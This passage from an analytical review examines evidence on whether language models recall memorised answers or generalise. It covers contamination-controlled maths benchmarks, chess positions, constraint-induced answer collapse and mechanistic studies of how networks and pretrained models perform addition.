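The worked examples are the best reason to doubt that the original success was recall. Sixteen examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%, and in base 8 they closed the gap with base 10. Sixteen examples cannot contain the answers to 1,000 test sums, and they do not change the model's weights, so GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed for base-9 addition despite its low initial score.

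Practice with the base-10 procedure is a much more plausible explanation for GPT-4's results on longer sums than memorised answers. On four-digit sums without examples, GPT-4 scored 83% in base 10 and 15% in base 9. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation, but a general procedure applied with frequent errors would also produce a steep decline in base 9. Under the p^L formula from Schaeffer and colleagues, doubling the number of digits squares the accuracy, so the two-digit accuracy of 38.6% in base 9 predicts the four-digit score of 15%. The formula is rough, since it predicts 96% for base 10 rather than 83%. Still, there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have reached 83% by storing finished sums.

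Changing a rule may also make a task harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. In another task, the model had to name a given note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the melody in its usual key first and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. A model that did the same would make more mistakes even if it had the ability. However, Wu and colleagues point out that needing to start from the usual key is itself a kind of dependence on the familiar case.

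### New questions for an old exam

A less drastic control keeps the rules and replaces the questions. GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, has been public since 2021, so copies of its questions may well have ended up in training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a replacement, GSM1k, with 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from any language model. In one of them, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know the price at which he should sell to make $24. (The answer is $44.)

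The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match with human annotators. Nineteen annotators tried to pick out the new problem from a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K also scored about equally well on both sets.

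Models scored up to 8% lower on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8K. Most versions of Phi and Mistral lost accuracy, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test questions tended to lose more (r² = 0.36), which suggests that some had partly memorised them. But memorisation accounted for only a small part of the models' success. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k and still solved over half of it.

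Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong enough model learns elementary reasoning even if it has also seen the test. They note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and that the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. This is a reasonable guess, but outsiders can't inspect the company's training process. The GSM1k questions were private at the time, but Zhang and colleagues promised to publish them by June 2025, so GSM1k is no longer a safe control for memorisation in newer models.

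Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then automatically filled in each template 50 ways. Each model took all 50 versions of the resulting 100-question exam. The gap between a model's best and worst scores was more than 12% for Gemma2-9B and about 15% for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider this a sign of fragile reasoning, because every version requires the same steps.

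Chance could account for a spread of that size. If a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right, its scores on 100 questions have a standard deviation of four points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores typically differ by about 18 points. The averages are more informative. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than their average on the rewritten ones, as contamination would produce. But all the models answered the same original questions, so the pattern could also arise if those questions happened to have slightly easier numbers.

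Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing only the names in questions made little difference to average accuracy, but changing the numbers lowered it. A model that had memorised whole questions word for word should have had trouble with new names too. The sensitivity to numbers fits better with Razeghi and colleagues' finding that GPT-J multiplied common numbers more accurately than rare ones. Harder arithmetic is probably not the main cause of the drop, because Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers in similar ranges to the old ones and checked that the models could handle the calculations.

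Their best-known test adds an irrelevant clause to a maths problem. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause did not help some of the models.

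Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The kiwi error does look like a familiar method misapplied, because in most school problems every number is needed and a phrase such as "but five of them" means that something should be subtracted. It doesn't look like a memorised answer, because the model got 185 by calculating correctly with the wrong quantities.

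Familiar methods can also explain success on new questions. Nobody had published the problem about Lee's shares before the test, so no model could have memorised its answer. But exercises about prices and profits are common, and a model can solve this one by dividing the profit by the number of shares and adding the result to the price, a method it has seen many times with other numbers. Ruis and colleagues found worked procedures like this among the most influential documents. Only a problem that requires a new method would rule out both a memorised answer and a familiar method.

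The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are outdated. But inferring a mechanism from scores has the same flaw whatever the model's age.

### Chess at three distances from known games

A question is rarely either familiar or new without qualification, and in most subjects it's hard to say how far it lies from the nearest known case. Chess makes this easier, because huge databases record which positions have occurred in play. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, assembled three groups of 500 positions:

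- Known positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in the Lichess Masters database, which covers more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
- Nearby positions came from ten random legal moves by each side from the normal start. The researchers discarded any that appeared in the database, but those that remained still looked like openings, with most of the pieces on the board and recognisable rows of pawns.
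- Random positions consisted of the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side, scattered over the board. Human play would almost never lead to them.

Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to name the best move. One of the known positions was the Ruy López, a very common opening, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning both chose a standard pawn move. In one of the random positions, White was in check, so it had to respond to Black's attack on its king. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning instead tried an illegal knight capture.

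Pleiss and colleagues measured the quality of a move by its centipawn loss. The chess engine Stockfish evaluated the position before and after the move, in hundredths of a pawn and from the mover's side, and the loss was

ℓ = min(max(0, e_before − e_after), 1000).

The best move costs nothing, and a move that throws away a knight costs about 300. An illegal move counted as 1,000. The share of illegal moves rose with distance from known games in almost every case:

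| Model | Known | Nearby | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

These figures are based on moves the models gave in computer notation. The results in standard chess notation followed the same pattern. In March 2026 the researchers added two newer models at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of known positions, 8.2% of nearby ones and 51.6% of random ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Claude's last figure is partly due to a limit on answer length, which cut off 200 of its 500 replies about random positions. Excluding those replies, the figure was 54.3%.

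The quality of legal moves also declined. In random positions, no GPT model without extended reasoning chose better moves than a program that picked legal moves at random. Part of this decline must come from the difficulty of the positions. Leela Chess Zero, a strong neural-network engine, lost 3.9 centipawns per move in its best group of positions and 53.7 in its worst, a ratio of about 14. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about 16 times as much in random positions as in known ones. Leela trained by playing against itself, so random positions may be unfamiliar to it too, but its results hardly support the idea that only language models show a large ratio.

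Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves because the rules are the same in every position. A player who knows them should get slower in strange positions without breaking them more often. The argument is sound in principle, but the side to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the known and 3.4% of the nearby ones, and check rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with check and only 0.9% of those without. It could therefore apply the rules to arrangements of pieces unlike any in human play, and nearly all its illegal moves in the random positions occurred when it was in check.

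That doesn't remove the effect of distance for the other models. When the king was not in check, GPT-4o still made more illegal moves in random positions than in nearby ones (51.7% compared with 32.7%). Familiarity may also partly explain the failures with check, if models have seen few such positions, but the study cannot separate this from the extra work that check involves. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their design is observational. They propose a better comparison, between rare but reachable positions and common ones with the same material and number of legal moves.

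Pleiss and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation is less convincing. They base it on the gain per token, which was smallest in random positions. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a known position at the moderate setting and about 17,000 on a random one, and the additional reasoning reduced its average loss by 77% in known positions, 85% in nearby ones and 65% in random ones. Yet the largest proportional gain came in nearby positions, none of which appeared in the database, and reasoning also eliminated illegal moves there. It's hard to see what the extra tokens could have amplified in these positions except memory of general principles and rules.

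### Problems without a published answer

New school problems and random chess positions are new examples of familiar kinds of problem. Unsolved mathematics problems are a stronger test because, as far as anyone knows, neither the answer nor a complete route to it has been published. The FrontierMath Erdős set, from the research institute Epoch AI, contains 68 such problems. In September 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

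Solving two of these 68 problems is remarkable, although it would be a low score on an exam. If the solutions are correct and no forgotten paper contains them, the model cannot have retrieved either of them. It may still have assembled them from known techniques, as mathematicians usually do, so the result is weak evidence about whether the methods were familiar. The 66 failures are even weaker evidence, because professional mathematicians have not solved those problems either, and nobody concludes from this that they have merely memorised the mathematics they know.

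ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive environments, like simple video games, in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of them. Pleiss and colleagues include among their evidence that language models generalise poorly the leading models' scores of below 1% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. But that September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, manages the record of what has happened so far and carries out the model's actions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so this is the score to compare with theirs.

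On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. Because both scores come from the same model, the 37-point gap between the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness cannot be due to what the model saw in training. When the model failed on the Standard harness, it had therefore often lost track of something or used its context badly in an environment it was able to solve.

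High scores on unseen environments rule out memorised solutions. They don't show whether the developers trained the model on similar games. If they did, the model may have practised exploring unknown games. Anyone who attributes the rise from below 1% to familiarity needs evidence of such training, because ordinary web text made the environments no more familiar in September than in March.

### When a model fails at something it can do

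A model can fail at a task even when it clearly has the knowledge, although failures on new items often suggest that earlier successes were recall. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) asked models ordinary questions, such as how gradient descent works, and added a trivial writing constraint such as "Do not use any commas in your response". With the comma constraint, the average answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shrank from 685 tokens to 297.

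They tested eight constraints on 40 questions with seven instruction-tuned models. Other language models compared the constrained and unconstrained answers side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered the subject. By these ratings, the constraints reduced comprehensiveness by 14% to 48%, depending on the model and the judge. Ten human evaluators who did not know which answer was which found similar losses in three of the models. The larger Llama-3.3-70B lost more than its 8-billion-parameter relative. In base models, which had no instruction tuning, the effects were small and inconsistent.

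The models still had the knowledge and could still write without commas. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let a model answer freely and then asked it to rewrite the answer without commas, the rewrite kept most of the original length. Llama kept 96% of the length this way, compared with 49% when it had to avoid commas from the start. The corresponding figures were 91% and 52% for Mistral, and 59% and 13% for Qwen.

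One explanation based on familiarity is that long passages without commas, or without the word "the", are too unusual for a model to sustain. The researchers tested this by measuring the perplexity of each kind of answer under the corresponding base model. If the explanation were right, the thorough rewritten answers should have had much higher perplexity than the unconstrained ones.

| Model | Unconstrained answer | Short constrained answer | Rewritten answer |
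|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

For Llama, the perplexity of the rewritten answers was only 1.15 times that of the unconstrained ones, so thorough text without commas or "the" was almost as predictable as ordinary text. The ratio was 1.51 for Mistral. Qwen is a partial exception, with a ratio of 2.54 that rose to 3.28 when the constraint was to avoid commas, where rewriting also recovered the least. Unfamiliar text probably contributed to Qwen's failure under that constraint, but it cannot explain Llama's failure.

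Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also argue that higher probability does not explain why the models fell back on short answers. Their evidence is that the short answers had no lower perplexity than the rewritten ones. This is true of Llama and Qwen but not of Mistral, whose short answers had a perplexity of 2.2, compared with 2.8 for the rewritten ones. Perplexity is also an average per token, so a short text can have a higher perplexity than a long one and still be far more probable as a whole, because fewer token probabilities are multiplied.

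The check is also limited because it measures how predictable the answers are to the base model, not how familiar the combination of question and constraint was from instruction tuning. The researchers propose that tuning taught the models a few templates for thorough answers, and that the models give a minimal answer when a constraint blocks a template's usual words. Qwen's average answer shrank from 448 words to 113 under a constraint that banned only opening phrases such as "Certainly!". If this explanation is right, the models depended on a familiar way of starting and organising an answer. The perplexity results rule out unfamiliar output as the main cause in Llama and Mistral, but the cause could still be an unfamiliar kind of request.

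Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also looked for the cause in the hidden states. They trained probes to predict an answer's length from the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At the middle layer, the probes explained 51% of the variation in length for Mistral, 75% for Llama and 93% for Qwen. On the base models they tested, the same method did worse than always guessing the average length. They take this as a sign that instruction tuning created the internal structure behind the collapse.

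Probes that merely detected the constraint could also produce these results. The data included questions with and without constraints, so such a probe would predict length well in any model that writes less when constrained, and best in the model that collapses most. It would fail in a base model whose answers do not get shorter. In Qwen, the probe already explained 77% of the variation at the earliest layer examined, before the model had done much processing that could amount to a plan. The researchers did not alter the hidden states to see whether the answers grew longer again, so their results show that the prompt's representation carries information about the coming collapse, but not that the representation causes the collapse.

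## Arithmetic mechanisms inside models

A test can rule out that a model recalled a stored answer without showing how the model got the answer. Researchers have come closest to finding this out for addition, because what a network has to compute is exactly defined. They first studied very small networks trained on data they chose, then looked for similar mechanisms in models trained on ordinary text.

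### Addition on a circle

The small networks learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. A network could store a table of 144 answers, one for each pair of hours, but the table would give it no way to work out a missing answer from the others.

The network could instead represent each hour as an angle, with 30 degrees per hour. 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. This works for every pair, including pairs that never appeared in training. The network needs only the position of each hour on the circle and a way to add angles, and it can learn the position of 9 from other sums, such as 9 + 1 and 9 + 4.

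In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind language models, to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that sums wrap around to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

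No test pair appeared in training, so the network could not have retrieved the answers. The individual numbers were familiar, however, because each appeared as the first number in about 34 training pairs.

The network turns each number a into the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa) of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The network then combines the coordinates of the two numbers:

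cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

On the 12-hour clock, 9 has the coordinates (0, −1) and 5 has (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With k = 1, the right answer would hardly stand out, because it would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network instead used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and each neighbour about −2.

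To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its errors much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced its loss by 70%. They also restricted the neurons' activity to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle, and the loss fell by half. When they removed only those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability (4.73). These results are very good evidence that the network adds by using the circles. Its initial representation of the numbers also contained a sixth frequency, but the later layers hardly used it.

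The same method showed when the network began to use the circles. During the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them increasingly, although its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. It then discarded the memorised answers, and its performance on unseen pairs suddenly improved. The structure therefore formed before the ability became visible, as it must if the geometric account is correct. The change depended on a penalty on large weights or something similar.

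Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, worked out how the sums a network has seen can determine its answers to new ones. Their simplest model represents each number a as a vector E_a, adds the two vectors and passes the result to a small network that names the answer. Suppose that it has learned 6 + 8 = 14 and that

E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8.

The small network then receives the same input for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8, so if it has learned to answer 14 for 6 + 8, it also answers 14 for 5 + 9, even if it has never seen 5 + 9. The vectors for 5, 6, 8 and 9 are the corners of a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues predicted the model's accuracy from the arrangement of its vectors, and the predictions agreed well with its actual accuracy.

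With too few training sums, many arrangements of the vectors fit the data, and most give wrong answers to new sums. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicted that a usable arrangement would start to form when the training data included about 40% of the possible sums, and the trained models changed at about the same point. This is a simple case of mediation, since the training data determine the geometry, which in turn determines the new sums the model gets right.

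The result is less surprising than it looks because the researchers built vector addition into the model, leaving it almost no other way to generalise. They therefore also trained a transformer on a 53-position clock without building in vector addition. In a two-dimensional picture, its number vectors showed no structure while the model was memorising but formed a circle by the time it generalised perfectly. The researchers point out that such pictures can miss structure, so the earlier picture does not prove that the network had none.

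### The clock and the pizza

Even when a network arranges numbers in a circle, it doesn't have to add them by adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer network to add numbers on a 59-position clock. One kind had normal attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, and the other had attention that stayed the same for every input. Both arranged the numbers in circles, but only the network with normal attention added their angles, a method the researchers call the clock.

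The network with constant attention averaged the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock, the average of 9 and 5 lies at 210 degrees, halfway between the centre and the rim. The average of 1 and 1 lies on the rim at 30 degrees. Both averages lie on the same straight line through the centre, on opposite sides of it, and the averages of other pairs that add up to 2 on the clock also lie on this line. Each answer has its own line, and the areas closest to a line look like two opposite slices of pizza. The network finds the answer by identifying which pair of slices contains the average.

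This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The average of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line, so it gives no information about the answer. Numbers that are nearly opposite cause similar trouble. The scores for an answer c show the difference:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 9 + 5, the extra factor in the pizza formula is 0.5, so the right answer scores half as high as it does for 1 + 1. In the clock formula, the distance between the two numbers doesn't affect the score.

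Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the networks apart. They isolated each of the main circles in the network with constant attention and found that the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Three more circles were plainly visible in its number vectors but gave only 16.7% accuracy by themselves.

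The kind of attention mattered because the clock method requires multiplying coordinates, which normal attention can do. The pizza method requires only absolute values, which simple neurons compute easily. Networks trained on the same data could also learn different methods after small changes to their settings or starting weights. Some networks used both methods at once, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

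This counts against any simple version of either account. Neither training data alone nor a circle in the hidden states determined which method a network used. Training data also did not determine which of Zhao and colleagues' runs would succeed. Someone who saw only the circles and the correct answers would have concluded that both networks add the same way, and would not have expected one to have trouble with opposite numbers.

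### Number helices in pretrained models

These networks were trained only on sums and could specialise in addition, but a language model has to use the same number representations for prices, dates and page numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for circular representations of numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three language models trained on general text. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

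They found that the models represent a number both by its position along a line and by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, and the researchers use the same word for the version with four circles. In formulas, the hidden state for a number a is approximately C·B(a), where

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

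and C is a matrix that they fitted to the data. Nine values therefore stand in for a hidden state with thousands.

The circle with a period of 10 represents the last digit. On it, 37 lies at 252 degrees and 25 at 180 degrees. These angles add up to 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 62. On the circle with a period of 100, 37 lies at 133.2 degrees and 25 at 90 degrees, and their sum of 223.2 degrees is the position of 62.

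To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum such as 37 + 25, then on another sum with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the hidden state for the first number with the helix version of 37 and measured how much GPT-J's score for the answer 62 increased.

| What they patched in | Largest increase in the score of the right answer |
|---|---|
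| The complete hidden state | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Main directions of variation in the states | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the complete state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result. Removing the helix from the hidden states hurt GPT-J's performance about as much as removing the states entirely. The helix's circles accounted for most of its effect, perhaps because its line is too noisy to distinguish 62 from 63.

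The helix did worse on some tasks than the main directions of variation, which assume no particular shape. When GPT-J had to multiply a number by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, while those directions raised it by 6.65. The helix also did worse on whole-number division and on a simple equation. The researchers conclude that number representations may have more structure than the helix captures.

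Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into a score for each possible answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock method, but they could not isolate how the neurons turn two helices into one. The pizza method also produces the cosine and sine of a + b, multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the numbers, so a helix for the sum is not enough to identify the clock method. To tell the two methods apart, researchers would have to check whether the sum's helix shrinks when the numbers are nearly opposite on a circle.

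The evidence is also weaker for Llama than for the other two models, even though Llama adds most accurately. At the last token, the helix for the sum affected Llama's answer less than it affected theirs. The researchers suggest that this may be because Llama's neurons are more complicated, and that the clock may be one of several methods that work together.

### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama3 models, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They reached a different conclusion, that language models do arithmetic neither with a general algorithm nor by memorising.

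They first used patching to find the circuit for each of the four basic operations. In Llama3-8B, these circuits reproduced an average of 96% of the full model's performance, by a measure based on the score of the right answer. They then found that, in the second half of the model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. It is active for 226 − 68, which is 158. No single rule like this identifies the answer, but several together can narrow it down. Suppose a second neuron favours results that end in 8 and a third favours results between 140 and 160. Of all the numbers up to 1,000, only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a bag of heuristics. Using an automatic procedure, they sorted 91%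 of the important neurons into types of rule they had defined.

The researchers tested the idea by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on problems where that rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and did less damage on other problems. They also took individual problems and removed neurons for several rules that applied to each one. This did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply.

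The rules were less successful at explaining mistakes. The researchers expected the model to fail where too few rules applied, but on average more rules applied to the problems it got wrong. The rules promoted the right answer slightly less strongly on those problems, but this finding doesn't explain why.

In Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000 of training. The small network had switched from one method to another, but Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that Pythia's rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. However, the model could already do arithmetic well at the first checkpoint they examined, so they would have missed any switch before then.

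A rule about results between 150 and 180 is more general than a stored sum, because it applies to thousands of problems, including ones the model has never seen. It is also much less general than an algorithm for subtraction. Both accounts could be right, because familiarity could explain how models learn such rules from sums that are common in their training text, and the internal account could explain how models use the rules to solve new sums.

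### Tracing one sum in Claude

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, adds 36 and 59. They replaced the model's neurons with features that are easier to interpret and traced how the features affected one another. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company's summary of the work, explains that models learn their own strategies during training rather than having them programmed in.

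Claude added numbers using two parallel paths, one that estimated the size of the answer and one that computed its last digit exactly. On the exact path, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 works like an entry in a small table of last digits, so part of the method looks memorised. But the table needs only 100 entries to cover the last digit of any sum of two whole numbers. The same feature was also active in text that contained no written sum, such as a citation where the year of publication depended on the journal's founding year and the volume number. The citation does not look like an arithmetic exercise, so a familiar-looking question cannot be triggering the feature. This reuse is better evidence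 of a general mechanism than another correct answer to a sum.

When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation is common in its training text, but it doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model. Their tracing method doesn't explain why the model attends to particular tokens, and it analyzes one prompt at a time, so a few traced sums can't show how often Claude uses the mechanism they found.

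### Where the accounts conflict

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one coherent algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues describe many independent rules and say that earlier work on repeating patterns in number representations gave only a partial view. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their accounts of how these models add can't both be complete.

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate geometry from circuits, because the helix describes how the models arrange numbers and the heuristics describe what neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to even numbers could get its information from the circle with a period of 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each important neuron in GPT-J as a mixture of waves that depend on a, b and a + b, and replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved roughly 75% of the performance. A wave with a period of 100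 is high over one range of numbers and low over another, so one team could see a neuron as part of a clock while the other saw it as a rule about a range.

Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons compute an angle together or each contribute separately to the answer. The experiments that switched neurons off do not settle this, because a partial loss of accuracy is compatible with both views. Accuracy fell only partly when Nikankin and colleagues removed one type of rule, which fits the idea of separate contributions. But the small pizza network also lost only part of its accuracy when left with three of its circles, even though it used a coherent method on each one.

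Claude's two paths fit both descriptions too. The exact path uses something like the circle with a period of 10, which records last digits, and the approximate path uses something like the line. But the feature for 6 and 9 looks more like a table entry than an addition of angles. Claude is also a different model, and experiments on the small networks have already shown that models may add in different ways.

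GPT-J multiplies common numbers more accurately than rare ones. A bag of rules could explain this if it contained more rules for common numbers. A perfect clock would treat all numbers alike, so it could not explain the difference, but an imperfect one could if the model places rare numbers less accurately on the helix. Familiarity would then act through geometry. Researchers could test this by comparing each number's distance from the helix with how often the number appears in GPT-J's training text.

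Neither account necessarily applies to models that split numbers into digits. The models in both studies encode a number such as 226 as a single token, whereas Gemma-2-9B splits it into three and must first combine the digits.

### Sums in digits and in words

A model that has a mechanism for addition should use it for "forty-four plus twenty-two" as well as for 44 + 22. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, using 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits, and each prompt included one solved example in the same format.

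The models did far worse with words than with digits. Their median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Every model followed this order, except for possible ties among the languages.

To locate the units that each format uses, the researchers paired every problem x with a version x′ in which plus and minus were swapped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They recorded the model's own answers to the two versions, y and y′, whether right or wrong. For any prompt z, the model's preference for the first answer is

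m(z) = log P(y | z) − log P(y′ | z).

They rescaled this to a score M that is 1 for the original problem and 0 for the swapped one. Patching every unit separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect of each patch from the slope of M:

attribution of unit i = (activation on x − activation on x′) × slope of M with respect to unit i.

De Varda and colleagues measured neurons at the last token of the prompt. For each format, they defined the circuit as the 1% of neurons with the highest average attribution. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one.

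| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means the English circuit shares about a quarter of its units with the circuit for digits. The Spanish circuit shares about 14% and the Italian circuit about 13%. Two unrelated circuits of this size would share about 1%, so even the Italian overlap is well above chance.

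With only 13 models, the correlations are imprecise. Their 95% intervals are about 0.34 to 0.92 for English and −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian, so the data do not show that the relationship is weaker in Italian. Better overall training might also increase both overlap and accuracy without one causing the other.

Comparing individual problems within one model avoids that difficulty. For each problem written in words, the researchers added up the attributions of the units in the circuit for digits and called the total the problem's loading. Problems that a model solved had significantly higher loadings than those it got wrong in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlations were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. Accuracy was close to zero when the loading was low. It was higher when the loading was high, but models still often failed, so the loading predicts failure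 better than success.

They confirmed this with real patches. While a model read the swapped problem, they replaced the activations of the units in the digit circuit with those from the original problem, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the shift was larger on problems the model solved than on those it got wrong, and the difference was significant in 32. The shift from patching random units predicted success much less well. These results show that the units in the circuit affect the model's answer.

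The method may partly detect whether a model is attempting the sum. It computes attributions from the model's own answers, even when those answers have nothing to do with arithmetic. Such answers would be wrong, and producing them would probably make little use of the circuit for digits. If they account for many of the failures, a low loading would indicate that the model had not recognised the problem as a sum, rather than that it had added badly.

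For Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared the loading with other ways of predicting success. They trained two probes on 2,000 problems in digits to predict from the hidden states or neurons whether the model would be right. They also used the average log-probability of the model's answer and its entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A regression with all five predictors divided up the explained variation in correctness:

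| Format | Loading | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The loading did at least as well as both probes in every format, even though only the probes were trained on right and wrong answers. Entropy did about as well as the loading in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. The loading still added significant information in all three languages, but entropy is easier to compute and works better for someone who only wants to know which answers to trust.

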